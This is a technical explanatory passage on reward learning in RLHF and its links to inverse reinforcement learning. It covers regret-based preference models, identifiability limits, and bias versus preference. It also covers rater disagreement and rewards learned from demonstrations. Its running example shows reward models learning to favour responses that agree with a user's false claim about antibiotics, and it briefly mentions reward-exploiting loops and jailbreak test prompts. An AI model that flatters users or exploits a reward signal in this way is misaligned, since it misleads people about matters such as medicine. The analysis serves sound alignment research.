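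In their tests on simulated robots, the demonstrations came from checkpoints of an agent that was still learning to run or hop. The researchers kept only poor demonstrations, in one condition the worst nine, and trained the reward model on 5,000 random pairs of 50-step excerpts. Across these tasks and a set of Atari games, policies trained on the learned reward often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration. The rankings in the robot tests came from the true score, so those results show what is possible with correct rankings. Human raters may rank less accurately.

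Brown and colleagues nevertheless call T-REX an IRL algorithm, and the definition of IRL doesn't limit a learner to the demonstrator's level. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis obtained policies that served an agent's preferences significantly better than the agent's own behaviour did. Brown and colleagues also cite a 2008 proof by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire that a learner can outperform its demonstrator if it knows which features raise the reward and which lower it.

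Learning from comparisons is also limited by what the rater can tell apart. Casper and colleagues cite a study by William Saunders and others in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even though they could take as much time as they wanted. Judging a backflip is far easier than performing one, but judging a subtle medical answer may be almost as hard as writing it.

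### A target for training or a measurement of values

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) found "little mention" of IRL in the RLHF literature, though they considered the two problems highly related. They attribute this to how RLHF developed, as engineers looked for a stable training procedure. Lambert's textbook repeats the observation.

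The engineering history also shows in how people assess reward models. Lambert and his co-authors chose the term "reward model" because it describes an optimisation target better than it describes an accurate representation of human values. They say practitioners judge a reward model by how well it serves the downstream task. The most common direct test is agreement with comparisons held back from training, and they put agreement between people and reward models at roughly 60 to 75%. Lambert's textbook calls this approach "empirical alignment", which means maximising performance on particular skills without measuring how well the model is calibrated to particular values. An IRL researcher would perhaps care more about whether the model had learned what a person values.

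The goal of recovering the true reward doesn't separate inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from learning from comparisons, because some IRL work has had more practical goals from the start. Abbeel and Ng settled for matching the expert's performance without recovering the true reward weights, and their work is still considered IRL.

The objection is more useful as a warning about what a reward model can support. Economists want the reward itself because they have to predict behaviour under conditions that have not occurred. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a tax on financial trades. Predicting its effect requires knowing what investors want from trading, not just how they trade today, because they formed their present habits without the tax.

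RLHF requires something similar whenever optimisation moves the policy away from the responses that raters compared. The reward model must then predict what people would prefer among texts they have never seen. It can pass the held-out test by learning whatever correlated with approval in the original data, and still be wrong about the new texts. So the further a developer optimises, the more the reward model's usefulness depends on its fidelity.

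### The fitted score may not be a reward

Everything so far assumes that raters respond to reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that they probably respond to something else.

Raters often see only part of a task. Christiano and colleagues, for example, showed them short clips cut from longer runs. The researchers' preference model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the partial return, which is the total reward inside each clip.

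Suppose a robot on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start with the robot on the same square, five steps from the goal. In one it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that raters will split evenly. Almost anyone would prefer the first clip, because the robot ends up three steps from the goal instead of seven.

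Knox and colleagues replace partial return with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the largest total reward obtainable from state $s$ onward. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip $\zeta$ is

$$\text{regret}(\zeta) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

The best possible total reward from the starting square is −5. The clip that moves toward the goal collects −2, and the best total from where it ends is −3, so its regret is zero. The other clip also collects −2, but the best total from where it ends is −7, so its regret is 4. If preferences follow the logistic function of the difference in regret, 98% of raters pick the first clip.

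Regret also splits into one term for each step. The optimal advantage of an action is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

the amount of future reward that taking it gives up compared with acting optimally. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages. Both models of preference therefore have the same shape:

$$P(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in \zeta_1} g(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in \zeta_2} g(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

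Training finds the $g$ that best explains the comparisons. This $g$ is the reward if raters judge by partial return. If they judge by regret, the same code and data produce the optimal advantage instead, and developers who call it a reward are mistaken.

The evidence for regret comes from an earlier paper by Knox and others, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In the human preferences they collected, the regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial return model did, and the rewards it learned led to policies better aligned with what people wanted. The experiments in the 2024 paper use synthetic preferences in small grid worlds, so they don't test whether raters of chatbot responses judge by regret, though it is plausible that they do.

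### Why the mistake can be harmless

RLHF can work even if developers have been training on the wrong quantity. Suppose first that they learn the advantage without error and treat it as the reward. The best action in every state then scores 0, so the highest total a policy can reach is 0, which it gets by always taking the best action. Those actions are also optimal under the true reward, so the mistake leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Learning is even faster, because each score already accounts for distant consequences. The reinforcement learning step is redundant, since the policy could pick the action with the highest score.

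Treating the advantage as a reward can do damage when the advantage is estimated with error. Adding the same constant to every step doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length. If the best actions come out at +0.1 instead of 0, a robot can collect unlimited reward by walking in circles forever, so it has no incentive to reach the goal. If they come out at −0.1, it gets the most reward by ending the episode as soon as possible, whether or not that is a good idea. Over 1,080 runs, Knox and colleagues found that the sign of the highest total available from a loop strongly predicted whether treating the advantage as a reward helped or hurt. Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode, where every step earns nothing, pushed the best scores back toward 0 and made a large difference to performance, but did not remove the bias entirely.

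Language models mostly escape this problem because of an odd feature of their training. A response affects what the user writes next, yet the usual procedure scores each response and optimises it as though the conversation ended there, so the discount factor between turns is effectively 0. (Lambert et al. give the discount factor in RLHF as 1, but they are referring to the tokens within one response, which all count equally toward a single score.) Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because rewards are supposed to accumulate, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, which already includes the response's effect on later turns.

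Suppose the model answers the antibiotics prompt by asking how long the user has been ill. The question doesn't help the user right away, so its immediate reward is low. But it may lead to much better advice on the next turn, and a rater who thinks ahead will prefer it to a hasty answer. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response each turn will then ask the question when it should, without planning ahead.

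When the conversation ends with the response, the two models of preference coincide, because there are no later steps for regret to take into account. The difference matters only when there are many steps. Under the regret model, the rater must then do the planning that comparisons seemed to remove, by estimating how well things could go from the current state. The regret model also brings RLHF closer to IRL, because for two actions in the same state, $V^*$ cancels and the model becomes the Bayesian IRL formula with two options and $\beta = 1$.

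A drawback of this reading is that an advantage depends on what happens next as well as on what people want. If users started to ignore clarifying questions, asking one would become less valuable, and a score learned from the old conversations would be out of date even though people's goals had not changed.

### What the label commits a developer to

How a developer describes the reward model affects what they have to defend. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a response that agrees with a user's mistaken claim about antibiotics over one that corrects it, and the reward model scores the agreeing response 0.85 higher. That difference is correct as a prediction of ratings. A developer who uses it that way has to defend only the claim that future raters and prompts will resemble past ones.

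Treating the 0.85 as a measure of what people want is an inference about goals, which requires further assumptions. The raters must have chosen based on the responses, not just to finish the batch. They must have been able to tell which response was better. Their mistakes must be random and become rarer as the difference in quality grows. The developer must also know whether they judged the response alone or the conversation it would lead to. A researcher who infers goals from taxi drivers' routes must make similar assumptions and two that comparisons avoid, namely that the drivers were able to do what they wanted and that the researcher knows which routes they considered.

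Training a policy against a reward model's score turns a prediction of ratings into a goal. This makes it difficult for developers to claim only that the score predicts ratings, even if all they want is a useful model. High predicted approval is a reason to produce a response only if approval tracks something worth having.

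## What comparisons cannot settle about the reward

Even unlimited comparisons, from raters who choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, would not fully determine the reward. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether any amount of data could narrow the possible rewards to one. Some of the remaining ambiguity has no effect on the trained policy, but the rest can change whether the best policy corrects a user's mistake about antibiotics or agrees with it.

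### Constants, scale and the information in noise

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies each kind of data by the changes to the reward that would leave the data unchanged. If two rewards produce the same data, we cannot tell them apart, however much data we collect. The paper applies the same test to what a developer does with the reward. A developer who only wants a policy doesn't need to choose between two rewards that lead to the same one. So ambiguity does harm only when rewards that fit the data equally well lead to different results.

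Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes neither the comparisons between them nor the optimal policy. For example, adding 5 to every score for the antibiotics prompt multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(5\eta)$, so the factor cancels. The constant matters only if the developer compares scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every response that scores below a fixed cutoff.

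When each token has its own reward, the rewards can change in more ways without affecting comparisons of whole responses. Potential shaping assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each partial text $s$, and zero to finished texts, then adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for the token that turns $s$ into $s'$. Over a whole response the intermediate terms cancel, so the total changes by $-\Phi$ of the prompt, which is again a constant. Comparisons of whole responses therefore can't determine which token earned the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of arbitrary fragments, down to single steps, would determine this, provided that raters follow the Boltzmann formula with a known $\beta$.

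Comparisons also cannot separate the scale of the reward from $\beta$, but this is harmless in the simplest case. A developer who assumes the wrong $\beta$ gets a reward that is off by a constant factor, and can correct for it by adjusting $\eta$. This works only if $\beta$ is the same for all prompts. If raters judge code more carefully than medicine, the fitted reward differences for medical prompts will be too small relative to those for code, and no single $\eta$ will correct both.

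Noisy comparisons can reveal more about the reward than perfectly consistent ones. Perfectly consistent raters would always choose a response that corrects the user over one that agrees, whether its reward was higher by 0.1 or by 10. Boltzmann-rational raters choose it 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so their error rate shows how large the difference in reward is. RLHF needs the size of these differences as well as the ranking, because its objective weighs reward against departure from the base policy. But inferring the sizes depends on the assumed form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on this assumption, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes in this way.

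Demonstrations leave at least as much about the reward undetermined. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and any reshuffling of reward among an action's possible outcomes that preserves the average. Reshuffling is impossible within a chatbot's response, where each token has one certain outcome, but becomes possible when the process includes the user's unpredictable reply. If users then started to reply differently, a reward inferred from the old conversations could be wrong by any amount in the situations where their replies had changed.

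In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) encountered this kind of ambiguity with language models whose true reward they knew. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They treated the trained model's non-toxic outputs as expert demonstrations and looked for a reward that separated them from toxic outputs by a wide margin. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

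Joselowitz and colleagues obtained a reward model from each of 60 passes through the data. For the smaller language model, they show eight that performed about equally well but scored sentences differently. Some penalized toxic sentences heavily, while others gave non-toxic sentences large bonuses. They consider this variety a strength, since a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But some of the differences may not be meaningful, because subtracting a constant from every score turns a bonus for clean text into a penalty for toxic text without changing the best policy.

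They also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of a toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward and to 6.7% with the original. The larger model barely improved with either. However, the algorithm's input identified which outputs were toxic from the start, so this was an easier task than inferring a goal from behaviour alone.

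### A preference and a bias can look identical

Suppose that 73% of raters choose the response that agrees with the user about antibiotics. The log-odds of that choice are 1, so the Bradley–Terry model puts the agreement 1 point above the correction. But the log-odds reflect everything that affects the choice, including any bias, and the following explanations all predict the same data:

| Value of the agreement minus the correction | What else affects the choice | Share choosing the agreement |
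|---|---|---|
| +1 | Nothing | 73% |
| 0 | A habit that adds 1 to the agreement | 73% |
| −1 | A bias that adds 2 to the agreement | 73% |
| −1 | Raters tend to pick the worse response ($\beta = -1$) | 73% |

More raters would only measure the 73% more precisely, but the choice of explanation matters for training. If the base policy produces the agreement three times as often as the correction, optimising the fitted reward at $\eta = 2$ gives the correction a 4% share. If the correction is really worth 1 point more, its share should be 71%. Giving suspect labels a lower $\beta$ would make them count for less, but no positive $\beta$ makes a vote for the agreement count as evidence for the correction.

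Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and wants to recover $R$.

Without assumptions about the planner, a person's behavior cannot narrow down their reward, because for any policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$, some planner turns $R$ into $\pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought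 to be follows from statements about what is. They also use an earlier theorem to show that whatever policy a machine adopts without assumptions about the planner, some reward that fits the evidence would make its shortfall from the best policy at least half as large as the worst possible.

The usual remedy when many theories fit the data is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. They then exhibit three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

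- The person wants nothing, and the planner always returns $\pi$.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any explanation that fits into a description of the policy. So no such explanation can be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. Each absurd explanation consists of that description plus a few simple operations, so its length is close to the minimum.

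A sensible explanation has to include how strongly each bias acts. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number are influenced by those digits when deciding what to pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such details. They therefore expect sensible explanations to be longer than the absurd ones, but offer this as a conjecture.

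Their other result against simplicity does not depend on the conjecture. Take the true planner and reward, put a minus sign in front of the reward, and have the planner reverse the sign before it starts planning. The behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. A preference for short programs therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite. (The choice of programming language affects these lengths, so the results hold for languages that can express such operations briefly.)

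### What modest assumptions restore

The theorem allows planners that nobody would attribute to a rater, including one that ignores the reward. The Bradley–Terry model goes to the other extreme and allows only one planner. It determines the reward up to the constants above, but largely because it assumes that raters have no systematic bias. Armstrong and Mindermann think there are many options between these extremes. People routinely judge each other's motives and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

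Evidence about how a person decides could also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and believe, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and believe from his confidence that his hand is better. Her decision fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. If we could see whether her reasoning uses the cards or her opponent's behaviour, we could tell the two rewards apart, as long as we knew what the parts of that reasoning stood for.

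Some researchers write a specific bias into the planner. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, where people overvalue immediate rewards. Someone with this bias may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days take the $100 rather than wait another day for $110. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a way to make IRL's model of people more realistic, but doubt any such model will ever be free of error.

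Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. The student's mistake was underestimating the work, but an algorithm that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

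Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough, because someone who maximises a reward everywhere behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative everywhere. So they tried adding one of two further assumptions, either that the researcher knows the true reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

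Both apply to the antibiotics example. Suppose researchers find prompts where they know that the correction is worth 1 point more, but 73% of raters still choose the agreement. That is log-odds of 1 in favor of the agreement, so the bias must be 2 points. If the bias is the same on other prompts, researchers can subtract it. Where 95% of raters choose the agreement, the log-odds are 3, so the agreement is better by 1 point. Where 62% choose it, the log-odds are 0.5, so the correction is better by 1.5 points. But the bias may differ between prompts. A rater who notices a false claim in arithmetic may miss one in medicine, and Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different domains.

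Assuming that raters are close to optimal rules out the rater who prefers worse responses. But we still can't tell a real preference for agreement from a 2-point bias without also assuming a limit on how large a bias can be.

Shah and colleagues tested their methods on simulated people moving through small grids. Some of these people were short-sighted, some discounted hyperbolically, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping. Each type also had a version that chose noisily. Planning with the inferred reward earned, on average, the following share of the best possible reward:

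| What the algorithm assumed or learned | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are optimal | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86% |
| Learned the planner with no such start | 3% |

Learning a bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced performance. For optimal demonstrators, inference earned 98% with an exact model of their planning and about 87% with a learned planner.

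The last row of the table illustrates the theorem. Without a push toward rationality, the algorithm found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour, but the reward was worthless. The pair still predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions 72% of the time, against 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. A held-out test like the one developers use for reward models would have favoured the worthless reward.

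### Small errors in the model of the rater

No model of raters will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models tolerate. If the aim is only to find the best policy, assuming Boltzmann rationality gives the right answer whenever people choose the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact probabilities. If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, the only error the model tolerates is a wrong $\beta$.

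In the example with the 2-point bias, even the weaker condition fails, because most raters choose the worse response. Finding the best response is also not always enough, because RLHF compares policies that mix good and bad responses in different proportions.

These results concern whether the inferred reward exactly matches the true one, not how large any error is. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study the size of the errors in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. One of their two very different conclusions is that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce a huge error in the reward. Their construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which is possible when actions vary continuously. They consider this unlikely in practice.

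Their more hopeful result assumes that choice probabilities respond smoothly to the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further never reverses that preference. If $\theta^*$ is the true set of reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{true}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{assumed}})\big],$$

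where $c$ measures how sharply the choices respond to the reward, and the divergence compares how the person really behaves with how the model says they would behave given the true reward.

In the antibiotics example, the divergence and the squared error in the reward shrink together. With a 2-point bias, the model predicts that 27% of raters will choose the agreeing response, but 73% do. The divergence is 0.46 and the squared error is 4. If the bias and the true difference are both a tenth as large, the divergence falls to 0.005 and the squared error to 0.04, both about a hundredfold drop. The fitted reward is still slightly higher for the wrong response. Hong and colleagues don't guarantee that a small error in the reward leads to good behaviour, because some environments magnify small differences between rewards.

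They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the position of the pad. The theory also assumes that the data are enough to identify the reward, so it does not address the ambiguity between a bias and a preference.

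Other researchers are more pessimistic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than irrationality itself did. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. An algorithm that assumes the person saw both will infer that the distant reward isn't much better. If the algorithm correctly models how people go wrong, their irrationality can even make their goals easier to infer. The researchers seem to disagree mostly about which errors to expect. Hong and colleagues' optimism depends on real biases being smooth, and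 their evidence comes from a few simple tasks.

### Pooling raters who disagree

A figure of 73% can also mean either that each rater chooses the agreement 73% of the time, or that 73% of raters always choose it and the rest never do. Developers usually train the reward model on raters' combined answers without identifying who gave each one, so it fits the same score in both cases.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity, instructions and biases. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the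 grants, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

The same can happen with antibiotics. Suppose 70% of raters value the agreement 1 point more because it is pleasant, and 30% value the correction 10 points more because they would otherwise take the wrong medicine. The correction is better by 2.3 points on average. But if all raters choose the response they value more, the fitted reward is 0.85 higher for the agreement, because the comparisons record which response each rater prefers but not by how much.

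Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule. A response's rank can therefore depend on what else raters compared it with. Suppose 60% of raters rank the agreement first, the correction second and an evasive reply last, while 40% rank the correction first, the evasion second and the agreement last:

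| Response | Beats the agreement | Beats the correction | Beats the evasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Correction | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Evasion | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The Bradley–Terry fit gives the correction the highest reward, about 0.3 above the agreement, even though most raters prefer the agreement. It predicts that the correction will beat the agreement 58% of the time, but raters choose the correction only 40% of the time. If developers remove the evasive reply from the data, the agreement gets the highest reward.

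The rule also gives raters a reason to lie about their preferences. If those in the majority pretend to like the correction least, its average falls to 40% and the agreement wins with 60%.

Even with pooled comparisons, the fitted reward normally ranks responses by their average value to raters if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently. This fails when some responses divide raters more than others, as is probably the case with the correction and the agreement. In general, no method can recover the average values from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The average is also a debatable target, because it gives great weight to the few people with the most extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to them could be dangerous.

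Researchers looked for hidden context in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the model had no information about which instructions a rater had followed. The researchers' method replaces the single score for each response with a distribution of scores, whose spread reflects disagreement that more data would not remove. In one version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in reward in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

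This mixture affected which responses the reward models scored higher. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. When the researchers scored each response by the low end of its distribution, which penalises responses that divide raters, the rate fell to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

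## What reward models take from demonstrations and from pretraining

A reward model picks up the habits of people other than its raters. Most of the responses that contractors ranked for OpenAI's InstructGPT came from a model trained to imitate written demonstrations. Reward models also usually start as language models trained on web text. A score can therefore reflect what demonstrators did, or what the pretraining text contained, even if every rater chose carefully.

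### How imitation goes wrong over a response

SFT is behaviour cloning, so the worst case described earlier applies to it: with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in familiar situations, mistakes over $T$ tokens can grow with $T^2\varepsilon$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a short argument. Suppose the model is completely lost after its first mistake. The chance that this mistake comes at token $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ tokens, so the expected loss is

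$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

when $\varepsilon T$ is small. With 500 tokens and an error rate of one in 10,000, about 5% of responses contain a mistake, and those lose half their length on average. That is an average loss of 12 tokens. At 1,000 tokens the loss is 48, about four times as much, since mistakes are twice as likely and each one spoils twice as much text.

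In real text, though, a model can recover from a mistake. After writing that antibiotics kill viruses, it can still write "actually, that's wrong" in the next sentence. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that when an expert corrects the policy as it goes, total error grows only linearly with the number of steps if the expert could get back on track within a few steps of any mistake.

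More recent theory is also kinder to SFT. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses. Let $\mu$ be the demonstrator's policy, and suppose that some setting of the model's weights reproduces $\mu$ exactly. Then the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r] - \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

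for any reward that gives a whole response between 0 and 1. Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the response doesn't appear. This doesn't contradict *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which proves that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions. If every position in a response had its own separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with length. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so it need not.

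The weak point is the assumption that the model can reproduce the demonstrator. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when it can't. They measure the distance between two policies by how differently the policies distribute probability over whole responses. Even if the best available model's squared distance from the demonstrator is only $\varepsilon^2$, training on next tokens can produce a model whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 T$. They prove that every objective that sums a loss over tokens has this problem. Another method avoids it but requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. One of their examples of a model that can't match its demonstrator is a small model learning from a much stronger one, which is the setup in most of the experiments described below.

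All these guarantees are relative to the demonstrator, and Foster and colleagues stress that they don't assume the demonstrator is any good. If 30% of the demonstrations for prompts like the antibiotics one accept the false premise, a perfect imitator accepts it 30% of the time, and more demonstrations of the same kind only bring an imperfect imitator closer to that rate.

### A reward for resembling the demonstrator

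SFT leaves the developer without a score for new responses. Getting one from demonstrations requires something to compare them with, and the cheapest candidate is the model's own output. A developer can train a classifier, called a discriminator, to estimate the probability $D(x,y)$ that a response came from the demonstrator and not from the model. With equal numbers of each and unlimited data, the best discriminator is $D = \mu/(\mu+\pi)$. Its log-odds are

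$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{D(x,y)}{1-D(x,y)} = \log\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses these log-odds as a reward. This reward has the same form as the implicit reward in DPO, with the demonstrator in place of the optimised policy. It is also, up to a constant for each prompt, the reward that maximum-entropy IRL would infer if the base policy were $\pi$.

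This reward is high for anything the demonstrator does more often than the model, whether or not anyone wanted it. In the running example, the base policy writes the correction 25% of the time. Suppose demonstrators write it 75% of the time. Suppose they also format 90% of their responses as bulleted lists, while the model does so 10% of the time, and that format and content are unrelated. The rewards are then:

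| | As a bulleted list | As plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 3.3 | −1.1 |
| Agreement | 1.1 | −3.3 |

A bulleted answer containing the false premise scores 2.2 points higher than a true answer in plain prose. The reward model gives bullets twice as much weight as medical accuracy because bullets better distinguish the two authors.

Optimising this reward at $\eta = 1$ multiplies $\pi$ by $\mu/\pi$, so the best policy is an exact copy of the demonstrator, with 75% corrections and 90% lists. At $\eta = 2$ the policy overshoots to 96% corrections and 99.9% lists. Unlike imitation, learning a reward therefore lets a policy go further than the demonstrator, but it does so in every way that the demonstrator differed from $\pi$.

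Sun and van der Schaar warn that a discriminator trained to separate demonstrations from the model's own samples can rely mainly on verb choices or response formats, and so succeed without capturing what the demonstrations were meant to teach. They expect this to be worse when the model has already been through SFT, because its samples then differ less from the demonstrations in the qualities that matter, and incidental features make up more of the remaining difference. They therefore leave the demonstrations out of the discriminator's data and train it to separate the model's responses before SFT from its responses after SFT, so that both sets come from nearly the same network.

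They tested this on GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness, with demonstrations written by GPT-4. Of the three discriminators they tried, the one trained on responses from before and after SFT was best at choosing among sampled responses. On harmlessness, GPT-4 as judge preferred its choices 68% of the time and the plain SFT model's output 18% of the time. This discriminator also did about as well as a reward model trained on preference comparisons, winning on harmlessness (42% to 23%) and losing on helpfulness (32% to 38%). Training on the model's own responses removes marks that the model can't copy, but SFT can teach a model to use bulleted lists as easily as to give accurate medical information, and a discriminator would reward both.

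Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, instead kept the demonstrations and updated the reward as the policy changed, using the alternating algorithm described earlier. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model and a set of demonstrated dialogues, and tested the reward on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Average accuracy rose from 56% to 70% after two rounds. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 37% to 80%, but accuracy on safety fell from 62% to 49%, about chance. A plausible reason is that the dialogues contained few refusals, so refusing did not distinguish the demonstrator's responses from the policy's, but they did not test this.

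A discriminator isn't strictly necessary. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a single term to the SFT loss:

$$-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + \lambda\big(\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)^2.$$

The expression in the large brackets is, up to scale, the reward that the policy implies for a token, as in the token-level derivation of DPO but without a base policy. Penalising the square of this expression ties the probability of each token to the value of the text that can follow it. The method is ordinary SFT when $\lambda = 0$.

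This slightly improved summarisation, translation and mathematics in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and made their outputs more varied. The improvements were larger with long responses and small datasets, which is consistent with the theory of compounding error. Training the model on its own samples added little accuracy. The researchers attribute this to a language model's being able only to append text, so it can't fully undo a mistake.

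They also checked whether the implied rewards measured quality, using a version of the method that includes some of the model's own samples. The rank correlation between reward and quality was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics, while the rewards implied by plain SFT showed almost no correlation. But the measure of quality for summaries was word overlap with a reference summary, and a reward for resembling demonstrations should do well on that. The correlation was much weaker for mathematics, where the measure was whether the final answer was right.

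### PARED, a reward with eight named features

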